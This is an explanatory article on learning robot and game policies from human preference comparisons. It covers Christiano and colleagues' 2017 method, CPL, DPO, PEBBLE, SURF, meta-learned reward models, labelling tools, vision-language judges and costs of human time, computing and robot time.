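If A's total is 10 points higher than B's and the person picks B by mistake, the plain model gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, for a loss of 10. With the allowance for random answers, no probability falls below 0.05, so the loss never exceeds 3 and a single mistake distorts the training less.

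Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point or scale, so the program shifts and rescales each network's rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before averaging the three networks' rewards. The researchers also kept practice runs from ending early, for example when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed part of the task. For the same reason, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

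To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, predicts the answer with each network, and keeps the pairs for which the predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if the three networks predict that the person will choose clip B with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Unlike volume removal, this rule skips pairs of identical clips, because the networks all make the same prediction for them.

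The program requests comparisons more often at the start of training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, and the program requested the rest at a decreasing rate. On Atari, the program fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that those showing the policy's current behaviour had enough influence.

### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

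Most of the tests used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the learning program and used only to measure the result. They gave the contractors who answered the queries short rules for each task. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker when the clips were nearly equal. These tests therefore measure how well comparisons convey a goal already put into words, rather than how well they uncover a person's unstated wishes.

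On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives points to behaviour that usually comes before success, which would guide the policy earlier.

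Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic labels. The exception was the four-legged Ant, where human answers did significantly better. The instructions had asked people to favour robots that were standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the human-trained policies used 5,500 answers. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policies matched or came close to those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never reached that level. Training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels.

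In two games, the results depended heavily on what people could see in a clip. In Q*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true reward. The policy has to overtake other cars to succeed, and an untrained policy rarely does this by chance, but people also gave credit for progress towards overtaking.

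The comparison between human and synthetic labels is rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers collected in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 answers to stay level with other traffic much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted it. The researchers answered these queries themselves and judged the results by watching them, so these are demonstrations of what is possible rather than measurements.

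### What happened when parts were missing

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using synthetic labels. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the policy soon reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so rallies continued indefinitely. An untrained policy loses many points and wins few, which may explain why the early clips taught the reward model about losing points but not about winning them. The researchers concluded that people need to keep comparing clips while the policy trains.

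Replacing clips with single moments also hurt performance on the robot tasks, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

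On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement between the networks did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and suggest instead choosing queries by the expected value of the information each would provide.

They also fitted a reward model to the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the program kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better.

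### Judging by regret

The weak point of this design is the link between the reward model and the policy. A comparison gives information about a clip's total reward, but the policy trains on the reward at each moment. Suppose a three-second merge has a total reward of 3. The reward model would predict the same answer whether it gave the merge 1 point per second or all 3 points in the last second. In the second case, the policy gets no credit for the first two seconds, even if the person liked them. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch severely limits what a policy can learn from comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage also adds more networks and more settings to tune.

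Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, proposed to train the policy directly on the answers, with neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, CPL, assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Write V*(s) for the most reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards. Write Q*(s, a) for the most it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of that action is:

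regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Adding up the regret of every action in a clip gives the regret of the clip. The sum multiplies the regret at moment t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later moments less weight. The choice model then becomes:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(B) − regret(A)))

Suppose a car earns 1 point for completing a merge and nothing otherwise. Two clips end before the merge is complete. In one, the car is moving into a gap, and in the other, it has stopped at the roadside. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. But stopping has the larger regret, so the new model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car moving into the gap. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed this model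 and found that it predicted real people's answers better than total reward did.

### From regret to action probabilities

Nobody can observe regret, but Hejna and colleagues found a way to replace it with something the program can compute. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A number α sets the size of the bonus. If V* and Q* include the bonus, the best policy takes each action with this probability:

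π*(a | s) = exp(−regret(s, a) / α)

The more regret an action has, the less often the best policy takes it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

regret(s, a) = −α log π*(a | s)

The program can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the choice model. For each clip it computes a score S, in which π is the policy network in training:

S(A) = α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

If the person picks B, the loss is:

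loss = −log [exp S(B) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B))]

This is the loss from the Bradley–Terry model, with S in place of total reward, so training the policy is the same kind of calculation as fitting a reward model. The policy does not have to try out actions during training, because the calculation uses only the policy's probability of taking the actions already recorded in the clips.

For example, the policy might give the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the two in clip B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. If α and γ are both 1, exp S is the product of a clip's probabilities, which is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The predicted chance that the person prefers B is then 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.67. If they pick B, the loss is 0.41, and the next update makes B's actions more likely and A's less likely.

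This approach also removes the problem of the extra point per second that comparisons cannot reveal. A policy cannot include such a constant, because the probabilities of all the actions available in a state must add up to one.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers from people who judge by regret. With limited data, many different policies fit the answers equally well. In the example, the policy could halve the probability of all four actions and move the freed probability to actions in neither clip. Both products would fall to a quarter, so the prediction would stay at 0.67. But nobody has judged those actions, and they may be dangerous.

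To prevent this, CPL multiplies the score of the rejected clip by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.95, and halving all four probabilities raises it to 1.43. The loss now favors policies that stay close to actions in the data. Hejna and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the recorded clips before using the comparisons, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

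### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses nearly the same idea. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF for chatbots, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting link between the reward and the best policy π for a prompt x and a response y:

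r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In this formula, β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. The last term depends only on the prompt, so when a person compares two responses to the same prompt, it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. This leaves the difference between two log-probability ratios, and the program can train the language model on it directly. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but it expresses the reward through the policy instead of fitting a separate reward network.

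Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives a version of CPL that uses a reference policy and contains the same log-ratio.

If one clip begins in heavy traffic and the other on an empty road, the term with Z does not cancel. Regret has no such term because it compares each action with the best one available in the same state, so CPL can use pairs of clips from different situations.

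### Savings and costs of dropping the reward model

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL, which first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. When learning from images on one graphics card, CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

CPL used less computing without producing worse policies in their tests, which covered six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a drawer. When the policy received positions rather than images and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six. With images, the two methods were about equal unless there were many comparisons per clip. But a program labeled the comparisons, and it judged by regret, as CPL assumes people do. Hejna and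 colleagues say P-IQL should also have benefited from such labels, since the labels make the learned reward more informative at each step.

Results with real people were mixed. The datasets were recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots from D4RL, a popular collection, with 100 or 500 human answers each. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that offline reinforcement learning can produce good policies on D4RL even when the reward is wrong, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method has learned correctly from people's answers.

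For these tests, Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs. The main thing a policy-only method gives up is a separate reward model, which can judge behaviour that no person has seen, including behaviour the policy discovers later. A policy trained with DPO can also judge responses, since its log-ratios rank them, but perhaps less accurately. In tests with language models, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate preference model judged newly generated responses more accurately.

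DPO and CPL also require calculating how likely the policy was to take a given action. This is easy for a network that produces its output in discrete pieces, one after another, as a language model does. Some newer robot policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into a smooth movement but does not directly give the movement's probability. *CrossVLA* (2026) describes using DPO with such policies as an open problem and proposes a way to handle it.

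Skipping the reward model also doesn't show which moment led to the preference. *STARE-VLA* (2025) points out that applying DPO to whole robot runs cannot identify which stage of a task made one run better, and so divides the runs into stages and compares those.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that in theory, too, RLHF with a reward model, ordinary DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what people want. They also show that, for one kind of reward function, fitting a reward model first takes significantly fewer samples than DPO.

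### Comparisons on control tasks since 2025

Later experiments have not confirmed CPL's early lead. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested it on six Meta-World tasks with four kinds of dataset, some of which mixed runs from better and worse policies. P-IQL did better than CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations, and CPL often did worse than even imitating the preferred clips. Cho and colleagues say that their synthetic labels may have been noisier than Hejna's, but every method trained on the same labels.

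They trace the problem to CPL's definition of regret, which assumes that the policy will act perfectly after the action being judged. A robot may grip a door handle correctly and still fail because a weak policy chose its next movements. Without a record of which policy was in control, the learner may treat the failure as random. Their method records which policy produced each clip and adds a term for how far that policy is from the best one. It did better than P-IQL in 14 of the 24 combinations, with about 6 per cent as many adjustable parameters. An online version did about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that uses a reward model.

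Taranovic and colleagues tested several methods on ten Meta-World tasks, with recordings from four policies of different quality. These are the average success rates:

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without preferences | 46% | 57% |
| CPL | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer, a more elaborate reward model | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

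The synthetic labels came from the best policy's action probabilities, which again fits CPL's assumption about how people judge. CPL still did slightly worse than imitation with 50 comparisons.

PAWS, the paper's own method, is a compromise between the two approaches. It fits a scoring network to the comparisons, but then trains the policy to imitate the recorded clips instead of using reinforcement learning. Each clip is weighted by exp(score / λ). This λ, which is unrelated to the λ in CPL, sets how much more the best clips count. If λ is 1 and two clips score 1 and 3, the second counts about seven times as much as the first. The program adjusts λ so that a chosen share of the clips, 10 per cent in these tests, has most of the influence on training.

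Every action in a clip gets the same weight, so the program doesn't have to guess which moment made the clip preferable. To test whether this explained the improvement, Taranovic and colleagues used the same kind of scoring network to weight each action separately. Success with 500 comparisons fell from 78 to 67 per cent, which is good evidence that the mismatch between judging whole clips and scoring single moments hurts performance. But the recordings suited PAWS, since each clip came from a single policy and was fairly even in quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect it to do less well on clips that mix good and bad actions.

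Ten people also gave real answers on two of the tasks, each comparing 50 pairs. On opening a door, imitation without any preferences succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Two methods that used preferences did worse, CPL at 56 per cent and P-IQL at 64 per cent, while PAWS did better at 86 per cent. On pressing a button, all the methods that used preferences did better than imitation, though CPL only slightly.

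*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that fit a reward model with two that do not. On 16 simulated walking and navigation tasks, the best method with a reward model did better on average than the methods without one in all four groups of tasks, though only narrowly in one group. The comparison was not quite even, because two of the three methods with reward models could choose their own queries and the other two methods could not.

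When people answered the comparisons for robot-hand and robot-arm tasks, whether DPPO, which has no reward model, or LiRE, which has one, did better depended on the task. On handling a pen, DPPO scored 76 and LiRE scored 4.5. On pressing a button from above, LiRE succeeded 70 per cent of the time and DPPO 50 per cent.

In a more controlled test in the same paper, training worked better without a reward model. Yang and colleagues first trained a policy on unlabelled recordings to pursue many goals, each described by a list of numbers. They then used comparisons to find the list that best fitted people's preferences, and adjusted the networks at the same time. When they added a Bradley–Terry reward model to this process, average scores fell in all three groups of walking and running tasks, for example from 794 to 601 for a two-legged walker. The pretraining seems to have reduced the number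 of comparisons needed. On the four-legged robot, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 per cent.

For very large policies, the evidence so far favours reinforcement learning with live practice. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to pick up objects and put them down in a simulator. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, did better than DPO trained on recorded runs. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the reward was so sparse that many runs looked equally good, and because the recordings differed from the situations the policy met when it acted.

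In that experiment, the program computed the preferences for DPO from the simulator's reward instead of collecting comparisons from people. PPO trained on that reward directly, so it did not depend on an imperfect reward model. The result therefore shows the value of practice more clearly than the value of a reward model. Practice also takes a lot of computing, as *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes when it cites the study. The main PPO runs took about 42 hours on one high-end graphics card, for a single type of task in simulation.

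## What limits training: people's time, computing or robot time?

In simulation, people's answers and computing cost roughly the same, and practice costs nothing beyond the computing. On a real robot, practice time is usually the scarcest resource, because an arm cannot run faster than real time. A method that is cheap to run in simulation can therefore be too slow to use on a real robot.

### The bill for one training run

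Short clips are quick to judge. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average query. At four seconds each, the 700 answers for a simulated robot take about 47 minutes. The longest experiments, on Atari games, took about five hours of people's time. The researchers also estimated what an Atari run cost:

| Resource | Amount for one Atari run | Cost in 2017 |
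|---|---|---|
| People | About 5,000 answers, or 5 hours at the US minimum wage | $36 |
| Computing | About a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card | $25 |
| Practice | 50 million steps, or 926 hours of play at normal speed | Included in computing |

They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. Halving it would cut the total cost from $61 to $43, and even if the answers were free, the other costs would still come to $25.

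The reward model had already saved people the most time, because they watched only about five hours of video per game instead of all 926 hours of play.

The conclusion about diminishing returns depends on who answers. If a task needs an engineer who charges $50 an hour, five hours cost $250, ten times the cost of the computing. The estimate also covers only one run. A team that tries several settings pays for the computing each time, and usually for new answers too, because each run produces different behaviour to compare.

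An hourly wage also doesn't reflect the need to have people available at the right time. They had to answer while the policy was training, so the contractors signed up for time slots. When one of them didn't keep to the usual schedule, the simulated Hopper's progress became irregular.

Longer recordings take longer to judge. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. They took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. At that rate, 700 answers would take five hours instead of 47 minutes.

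The number of comparisons is a poor measure of people's effort. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but this took less than ten times as much of people's time because they showed people short clips instead of whole demonstrations.

### When the robot has to practise

The computer ran 926 hours of Atari play in about a day, nearly 40 times normal speed. A real robot arm can't be sped up this way. If training takes 10 million steps and the arm acts 20 times a second, practice lasts 139 hours, or almost six days without a break. The arm practises for about three hours for each minute people spend giving the 700 short answers. Someone also has to put objects back after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. Ten arms could finish in 14 hours, but they would still use 139 hours of robot time in total.

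Practice on the road is also dangerous. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, 139 hours of driving covers about 7,000 kilometres, much of it under the control of a policy that cannot yet drive well. The driving studies described so far used simulators, which removes the danger but makes the results depend on how realistic the simulator is. In those studies, people could also spend longer waiting for a query than answering it.

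For a large pretrained model in simulation, computing is likely to be the main limit. The 42-hour OpenVLA runs by Liu and colleagues took more than 50 times as long as giving 700 short answers. If such a model practised on a real arm instead, robot time would also limit training.

With offline learning, the robot doesn't have to practice during training, but someone still has to record it beforehand. Training in simulation and then transferring the policy to the real machine also saves robot time. Robot time is the biggest limit when training on hardware, and asking people fewer questions may hardly reduce it.

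### Reusing old experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer answers from people and less practice. Christiano's group had used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the policy's recent behaviour and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it many times.

Stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gives a walking robot 5 points for leaning forward, and people's later answers reduce this to 1 point. The stored experience still contains thousands of moments marked with 5 points, so the policy keeps learning to lean forward.

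PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored moment whenever the reward model changes. The rest of the record remains valid because a new reward model doesn't change how the robot moved. Recalculating takes some computing but no further practice by the robot.

The second part of PEBBLE improves the first questions. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and people learn little by comparing one twitch with another. So before asking anything, PEBBLE trains the robot for 10,000 steps to reach unfamiliar states. The reward for reaching state s is:

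r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest state in the stored experience. A state 0.1 away from s_k gets a reward of −2.3, while a state at a distance of 2 gets 0.7, so the robot gets more reward for doing things it has not done before. On a real arm acting 20 times a second, 10,000 steps would take only about eight minutes.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program answering the queries. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt Christiano's method with PPO, a newer algorithm than the original used. With the same number of answers, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

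The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part of PEBBLE contributed. A separate test on a four-legged robot showed that recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and that exploring first improved it further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt version of Christiano's method on two of the three tasks.

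Choosing queries whose answers were uncertain helped with the four-legged robot but not with the two simpler tasks, where PEBBLE's savings must have come mainly from better use of experience.

In demonstrations with real people, the researchers taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, whereas Christiano's group had used 900. They also used 200 answers to teach a walking robot to use both legs. When trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the robot had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. No behaviour took more than an hour of a person's time. But the researchers answered the queries themselves, and nobody compared the two backflips under the same conditions.

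### Letting the reward model label its own examples

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extends PEBBLE by adding answers that don't come from people. The program takes unlabelled pairs from the stored experience and uses the reward model to predict which clip a person would prefer. If the predicted probability for one clip is above a threshold, the program trains on that prediction as if it were a person's answer. The threshold was 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference in reward of about 4.6.

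SURF also crops the clips so that the model can learn something from an answer it has just predicted. It cuts both clips to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and assumes that the preference stays the same. The lengths must match because a longer clip would have more moments to add up.

For example, the model may give clip B a 0.995 probability of being preferred in the full pair but only 0.8 in the cropped pair. The program keeps the answer "B" from the full pair and trains the model to give that answer for the cropped pair too. This makes the model's judgements more consistent across different parts of the same behaviour. The program also crops the clips that people have labelled, so each human answer provides several training examples.

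On a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 answers to match SAC trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues compare this with the 2,500 answers reported for PEBBLE. At four seconds per answer, SURF's total would take 27 minutes and PEBBLE's 2.8 hours. With the same number of answers, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks and matched training on the true reward on four of them.

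The advantage was greatest when there were few answers. On a simulated walking task with 100 answers, the machine-made labels and the cropping each improved performance, and using both worked best. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse, probably because more of the machine-made labels were wrong.

All these answers came from a program that never made a mistake. If a person's errors make the reward model confident about the wrong behaviour, SURF can then train the model on more examples of the same error. The tests do not show how often this would happen. Cropping can also change the correct answer, because it may remove the end of a clip in which a robot knocks over a glass.

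### Learning from earlier tasks

Some tasks still take a lot of people's time, even with PEBBLE. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE used 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer in simulation, which is about 28 hours of work at four seconds per answer. To reduce this, Hejna and Sadigh first train the reward model on other tasks. A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer answers to learn about doors.

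Ordinary pretraining would look for one reward model that fits all the old tasks at once. But the tasks reward different things, so no such model may exist. Hejna and Sadigh instead use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for a good starting point. Write ψ for the weights of the reward network, Dᵢ for the comparisons from old task i, and L for the usual cross-entropy loss. MAML looks for the ψ that minimizes:

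Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) gives the weights after one small update on task i, where α is the step size. The outer L measures how well these updated weights predict the answers for that task. MAML therefore optimizes the starting weights for how well they do after a little training on any one of the tasks, regardless of how well they do before it.

Each time people answer more queries about a new task, the program restarts from the pretrained weights and fits them to all the answers so far for that task. A version that loaded the pretrained weights once and then kept training them did worse.

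Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested it on six new ones, using a twentieth of the largest number of answers given to PEBBLE. The resulting policies succeeded nearly every time on almost all the new tasks. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy with so few answers. On three of the tasks, giving the pretrained model half as many answers made little difference.

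A twentyfold reduction would cut 28 hours of answering to less than an hour and a half, but this counts only the answers for the new task. The comparisons for the ten old tasks came from known reward functions, which somebody had to write. The method suits a company or laboratory that will teach robots many related tasks, because the initial work can be spread over all of them. For a single unusual task, Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch could work better.

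The program chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but these pairs often looked identical to the real people who compared them. So the researchers added a button for skipping a pair, included more random pairs, and let the policy train for longer between rounds of questions. Each change either gave up some of the theoretical benefit of choosing pairs or used more practice. With scripted answers, choosing pairs by disagreement had helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

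With people's answers, PEBBLE failed to learn to close a window but made progress on closing a door. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, without using the handle. The pretrained reward model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pretraining that restricts the reward model too much.

They also tried the method on a Franka Panda, a real robot arm. The arm had to reach a position or push a block to one, and the only information about the goal came from the learned reward. The policies trained in simulation, with scripted answers, and then ran on the real arm. This table shows the average distance from the goal at the end:

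| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The few-shot method was closer every time, although its results for the first pushing goal varied widely. The policies practised only in simulation, so they used hardly any robot time, but the remaining errors show that this can reduce accuracy. An error of 6 centimetres may be acceptable for a rough reaching movement, but an arm that misses a door handle by that much cannot open the door.

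### Better answers instead of fewer

Lyu and colleagues interviewed their 12 participants and found that people often worked out their standards as they went along. One man first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, but changed his mind after seeing it pick up a fallen can. His earlier answers therefore reflected a standard he no longer held. Others overlooked details or found it hard to concentrate.

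FARPLS, the labelling tool they built in response, starts with pairs that differ in many ways, so that people see the range of possible behaviour before they settle on a standard. It marks important moments in each video and highlights unusual features. It also checks whether people's answers are consistent and shows people their progress.

In a test, 42 people each compared 105 pairs, some using FARPLS and others a conventional interface. The FARPLS users gave more consistent answers and found the work less boring, without a significant increase in mental effort, but they took significantly longer.

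Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many errors it prevents. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and people choose the wrong one at random 20 per cent of the time. Each answer provides 0.28 bits of information. If a better tool cuts the error rate to 10 per cent, each answer provides 0.53 bits, so people could spend almost twice as long on each answer and still provide as much information per hour. These error rates are invented. Greater consistency also does not always mean fewer errors, because a tool that highlights the wrong features could lead people to agree with one another and overlook what matters.

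### Pretrained models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can answer the queries instead of a person. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave such a model two images from a robot's practice and a one-line description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The model first described and compared the images. A second prompt then asked it to use that description to choose the better image or report no clear difference. The program discarded pairs with no clear difference, fitted a reward model to the rest and trained the policy with PEBBLE.

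Asking for the description first, rather than for an answer straight away, raised success on three of the four tasks tested.

A machine judge is attractive because training takes so many comparisons. Most tasks had budgets of 10,000 to 20,000, which would take a person 11 to 22 hours at four seconds each. The machine judge saves this time but does little to reduce the robot's practice time. On the drawer task, the program asked for 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps, so using all 20,000 would take 2 million steps. A real arm acting 20 times a second would need about 28 hours to complete them.

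Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. On every task except folding a cloth, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on comparisons from the true reward. When the task was sweeping a cube into a hole, the policies trained with the machine judge did better. The researchers suspect this was because the true reward, which was written by hand, also gave points for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

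The machine judge made more correct choices than incorrect ones on every task. Like people, it was least reliable when the two images showed similar progress. These errors matter most late in training, when a policy is fairly good and most of its attempts look alike.

Comparisons worked better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most scores were zero, and the reward model appears to have learned to predict zero for everything. Comparisons also worked better than measuring how closely an image matched the written goal. *RL-VLM-F* and *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describe these similarity scores as noisy and sensitive to the wording of the goal. The second paper trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's preferences, without a reward model.

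Wang and colleagues found that even with comparisons, the learned reward had many small dips during successful attempts at three tasks. Such dips can slow learning, because a robot may lose reward for a movement that brings it closer to the goal. On the cube-sweeping task, the reward was not highest when the robot had made the most progress.

The researchers had also made the images easier to judge. On the three robot-arm tasks, they moved the camera to show the object clearly, started the gripper close to it, and made the robot invisible. On a real robot, removing the arm from the image would require further image processing.

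A single image leaves out much of what people care about. It can show that a drawer is open but not whether the robot pulled it gently. Video would help, but the machine judge would still have only the written goal to work from. If two people want different things from a household robot but describe the task in the same words, the judge has no way to tell their preferences apart.

The study compared the machine's choices with the simulator's reward, not with people's answers. It therefore shows that a model can recognise progress on a clearly described task, which is easier than predicting a particular person's preferences. The two models, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Usage limits on GPT-4V also capped the cloth-folding task at 500 comparisons. When a model does the judging, the limit on the number of comparisons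 can be access and price rather than people's time.

### Splitting a fixed budget

If cheap judgements are less informative than expensive ones, a project has to decide how many of each to buy. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied a version of this problem in which two AI models each guess a number for every item, such as how polite a message is. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price, ρ, the person gives the true value, which also reveals which guess was closer. With a budget of B, the choice must satisfy:

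ρ × (number of true values) + (number of comparisons) ≤ B

If a true value uses as much of the budget as 10 comparisons (ρ = 10), a project with a budget of 1,000 comparisons could instead collect 100 true values, or a mixture, for example 50 true values and 500 comparisons.

Buying more comparisons cannot make up for having too few true values when those values contain information that comparisons lack. For example, a person comparing guesses of 10 and 12 will choose 12 whether the true value is 13 or 20, so the choice doesn't show whether both guesses are far too low. Dong and colleagues prove that in such cases the error of their estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero.

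They also derive a condition under which comparisons belong in the best mixture:

ρ > (information added by a true value) / (information added by a comparison)

Both amounts are measured relative to having only the AI models' guesses. If a true value adds six times as much information as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying when a true value costs more than six times as much. The proof assumes that the program can estimate these amounts accurately and doesn't choose which items get which kind of label.

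The method uses a first batch of items with known true values to estimate how the final error depends on the split, then chooses the split with the smallest estimated error. A more elaborate version also uses the items' features and the two guesses to decide which items should get the expensive label.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had already scored for politeness. Both versions of the method gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true values, and the more elaborate version was the most precise. But a program worked out the comparisons from the known scores, so they contained no human mistakes. The researchers were also estimating a statistical relationship, such as the link between politeness and phrases like "I think", not training a policy.

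The result applies most directly to robot tasks with a measurable outcome, such as how far a ball stops from its target. A team could measure some attempts exactly and have people compare the rest. The result is also a reason to be cautious about machine judges. If a pretrained model always prefers fast movements and the user doesn't, 20,000 more answers from the model will repeat the same error, while a few answers from the user could reveal it. For qualities such as a comfortable ride, though, there may be no true value to measure, and people's comparisons may be the best evidence available.

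## How is online preference learning related to reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Many systems are examples of both RLHF and online preference learning. RLHF, in its narrower sense, is a way of training, while online preference learning is a way of collecting people's comparisons. A team can do RLHF with comparisons it collected years ago, or collect comparisons online without fitting a reward model, as online versions of DPO do.

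The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 was an example of both, because people judged new clips throughout training. Chatbot developers often work in rounds instead. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes projects that paid people to compare answers from the newest model about once a week and then trained on the new comparisons. For its language model Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and added about 1.4 million in this way.

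### Two meanings of "online"

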